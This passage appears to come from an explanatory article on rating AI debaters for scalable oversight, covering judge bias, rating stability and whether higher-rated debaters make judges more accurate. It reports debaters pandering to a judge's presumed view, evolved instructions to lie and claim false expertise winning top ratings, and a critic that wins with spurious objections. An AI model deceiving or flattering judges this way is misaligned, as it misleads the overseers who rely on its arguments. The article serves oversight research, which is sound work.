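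Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could explain the result just as well. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side in an average of 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on each question, regardless of which debater defended it. If the judge shares the debaters' beliefs, as is likely for models with similar training, a debater arguing for its belief is also arguing for the side the judge already prefers. The two role-specific ratings would then differ even if the models argued equally well in both roles. Exchanging sides makes the overall ratings fair, but it can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of the side. A better test would use questions on which two models disagree and compare how often each wins when defending the same side.

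Another of their results fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The arguments that lost more debates therefore looked better in isolation, although GPT-5-chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku may also just judge arguments by different standards.

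The models also often chose to defend the judge's presumed view over their own belief when the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with them. A debater that picks its own side can thus raise its rating by guessing which view the judge holds.

### When a new debater joins

Ratings are most useful if they stay comparable as new models appear. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, built a benchmark for this purpose from 50 difficult exam questions. One debater defends the official answer, and the other proposes and defends a different one. The judge, GPT-4o, isn't told which answer is official. It can extend the debate to as many as five rounds, and if it still hasn't decided, the defender of the official answer wins. Each pair of the eleven models debated every question twice, switching roles, for a total of 5,500 debates.

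The researchers then added a twelfth model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained on the test questions themselves. This raised its accuracy on those questions from 50% to 82%, but it won only 46% of its debates against the original. (With 100 debates, that is compatible with no change, but not with a large improvement.) Adding it changed the other models' ratings as follows:

| Model | TrueSkill: before / after | Bradley-Terry: before / after |
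|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 492.0 / 489.4 | 1963 / 1981 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 468.1 / 468.2 | 1881 / 1904 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 326.3 / 326.5 | 1243 / 1271 |
| Mistral 7B | 281.7 / 281.8 | 1015 / 1039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the test | – / 315.2 | – / 1244 |

Cao and Zhao chose TrueSkill because its ratings moved less. DeepSeek V3, for example, moved by 2.6 points under TrueSkill and by 18 under Bradley-Terry. But all eleven Bradley-Terry ratings rose, by between 18 and 28 points. The average rating is 1500 both before and after a weak model joins, so the other ratings have to rise. This shared rise doesn't affect the predictions, which depend only on the differences between ratings.

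The differences between ratings hardly changed. DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell 6% under Bradley-Terry, from 82 to 77 points, and 11% under TrueSkill, from 23.9 to 21.2. On this evidence, Bradley-Terry is at least as stable as TrueSkill, and anyone concerned about the drift can hold one model's rating constant and measure the others against it. TrueSkill's advantage is σ, which measures the uncertainty in a rating and is useful when a new model has debated only a few opponents.

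Cao and Zhao want to test each new model against as few opponents as possible, since debates are expensive. If a new model beats one reference model and loses to a better one, they place it between the two and skip most of the other pairings. This works only if there are no strong cycles. With both roles combined, they found only one cycle among their eleven models, and it was marginal. It would still be wise to test a new model against a few opponents with different styles.

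The choice of judge also affects the ratings. Seven models separately judged debates among the same four debaters, and six of them produced the same ranking. But the gaps between debaters were smaller with some judges than with others. Mistral Large, the best debater, won 78% of its debates when GPT-4o mini judged and only 56% when Llama 3.1 8B did. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, kept failing to state its verdict in the required format, so the software declared the defender the winner by default and every debater won about half of its debates. We therefore can't compare ratings from different judges, even if they use the same formula and the same questions.

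### Whether better debaters lead judges to the truth

An overseer cares about skill mainly because it might help the judge reach the right answer. Role-specific ratings show when it will. Give each debater one rating for debates in which it defends the right answer, R_right, and another for debates in which it defends a wrong one, R_wrong. If the debater then argues against a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy is

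```
accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_wrong − R_right) / 400))
```

Suppose training raises a debater's R_right from 1000 to 1200 and its R_wrong from 900 to 1150. The debater has improved in both roles, so its overall rating would be much higher. But its advantage from being right has shrunk from 100 points to 50, so the judge's accuracy falls from 64% to 57%. A higher overall rating therefore comes with more accurate verdicts only if debaters improve more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

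*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. The debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of a speech and kept the one that a model found most convincing, without checking whether it supported the right answer. With debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the text nor a debate. The models are now old, but later researchers still try to extend or explain this result.

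Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared rewarding persuasion with rewarding truth directly. They evolved the instructions that tell a debater how to argue, without retraining any model. They started with 35 short instructions, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates". In each of 20 generations, debaters used the instructions in debates about short stories, the researchers discarded the worse half of the instructions, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. The debaters and the judge were all copies of the same Qwen2.5 model, but only the debaters could read the story.

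Under Persuasion Elo, each set of instructions has a rating, and the usual formula predicts which of two will win. Every match has four debates, so that each side defends the right answer and the wrong answer, speaking first and second. Under Truth Elo, the two debaters are a team, T, whose opponent is the question, q:

```
P(the judge is right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_q − R_T) / 400))
```

R_q is the difficulty of the question. A team rated 1100 has a 64% chance of leading the judge to the right answer on a question rated 1000. This allows some questions to be harder than others, but still assumes that a team is equally skilled on all of them.

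The researchers mainly measured overfitting, the drop in the judge's accuracy from the questions used for evolution to new ones. The table shows this drop in percentage points, first for Persuasion Elo and then for Truth Elo. A negative number means the judge did better on the new questions.

| Questions in each set | 7B model | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
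| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion Elo has the smaller drop in accuracy on new questions in 10 of the 12 comparisons. But the paper's headline figure, a difference of 13.94 points, comes from the smallest model and only three questions. With 100 questions, the difference is never more than about 3 points, and for the 32B model it favours Truth Elo. A small drop can also occur without high accuracy, since instructions that leave the judge guessing on both sets of questions produce no drop. Persuasion Elo predictably overfits less to the right answers, because it never uses them. The more useful finding for overseers is that accuracy on new questions was often at least as high under Persuasion Elo as under Truth Elo.

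In one run with the 7B model and ten questions, the correlation between the instructions' Persuasion Elo and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.892. This figure may overstate the case for choosing debaters by rating, because it includes a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad, with starting examples such as "You use incoherent arguments". Incoherent debaters lose and also confuse the judge, so including them would raise the correlation even if ratings were only weakly related to judge accuracy among competent debaters.

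Among competent debaters, the highest ratings can go to those instructed to deceive. In a run with 100 questions, instructions to argue rationally led for most of the 20 generations, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two. The deceptive instructions had evolved from short commands such as "You lie" into paragraphs that told the debater to present itself as the leading expert and claim overwhelming support from others. Reedi and colleagues advise against rewarding persuasion alone.

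Carro and colleagues did the opposite in their 2026 study, using the same model for both debaters throughout and changing only the judge. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Human judges were 57.6% accurate after the debate, which by the formula above corresponds to an advantage of 53 points for the debater with the right answer. When the judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it, a disadvantage of 17 points. Gemini 3 Flash was 96.0% accurate after the debate, an advantage of 550 points, but its accuracy was already 92.9% before the debate.

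These figures combine the effect of the debate with what the judge knew beforehand, so they don't measure debating skill alone. They do show that the gap between R_right and R_wrong depends on the judge as well as the debater, since the same model, arguing about the same claims, can help one judge and mislead another.

The study is consistent with the earlier ones because it never varied the debaters' skill. Khan et al. and Reedi et al. did change the debaters, but their judges couldn't see a text that the debaters could read. The debater with the right answer could usually find something in the text to support it, and a more skilled debater would find more. The judge also had no other source of information, so almost any honest evidence would help. Carro et al. suggest that their AI judges gained less because they already knew many of the answers or held beliefs that the debate had to overturn.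 No one has rated a wide range of debaters on questions without a hidden text and checked whether the higher-rated ones make people more accurate.

Until someone does, an overseer shouldn't assume that the debater with the highest overall rating will lead to the most accurate verdicts. It would be safer to collect questions with known answers, as close as possible to the real task, and have each candidate debate a copy of itself in front of the judge who will decide the real debates. The best candidate is the one whose debates lead this judge to the most accurate verdicts, even if it loses to some of the others.

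Developers can use the same test during training. A model that trains against itself always wins half of its debates, so they need to rate it against earlier versions to see any progress. If they rate the two roles separately, they can also see what kind of progress the model is making. In the self-play experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the critic that Wells and colleagues trained learned to win with spurious objections. Overall ratings would have risen in both cases, but the gap between R_right and R_wrong would have distinguished them. A developer who sees that gap shrinking should therefore stop training or find a better judge, even if the debater is still winning more often.
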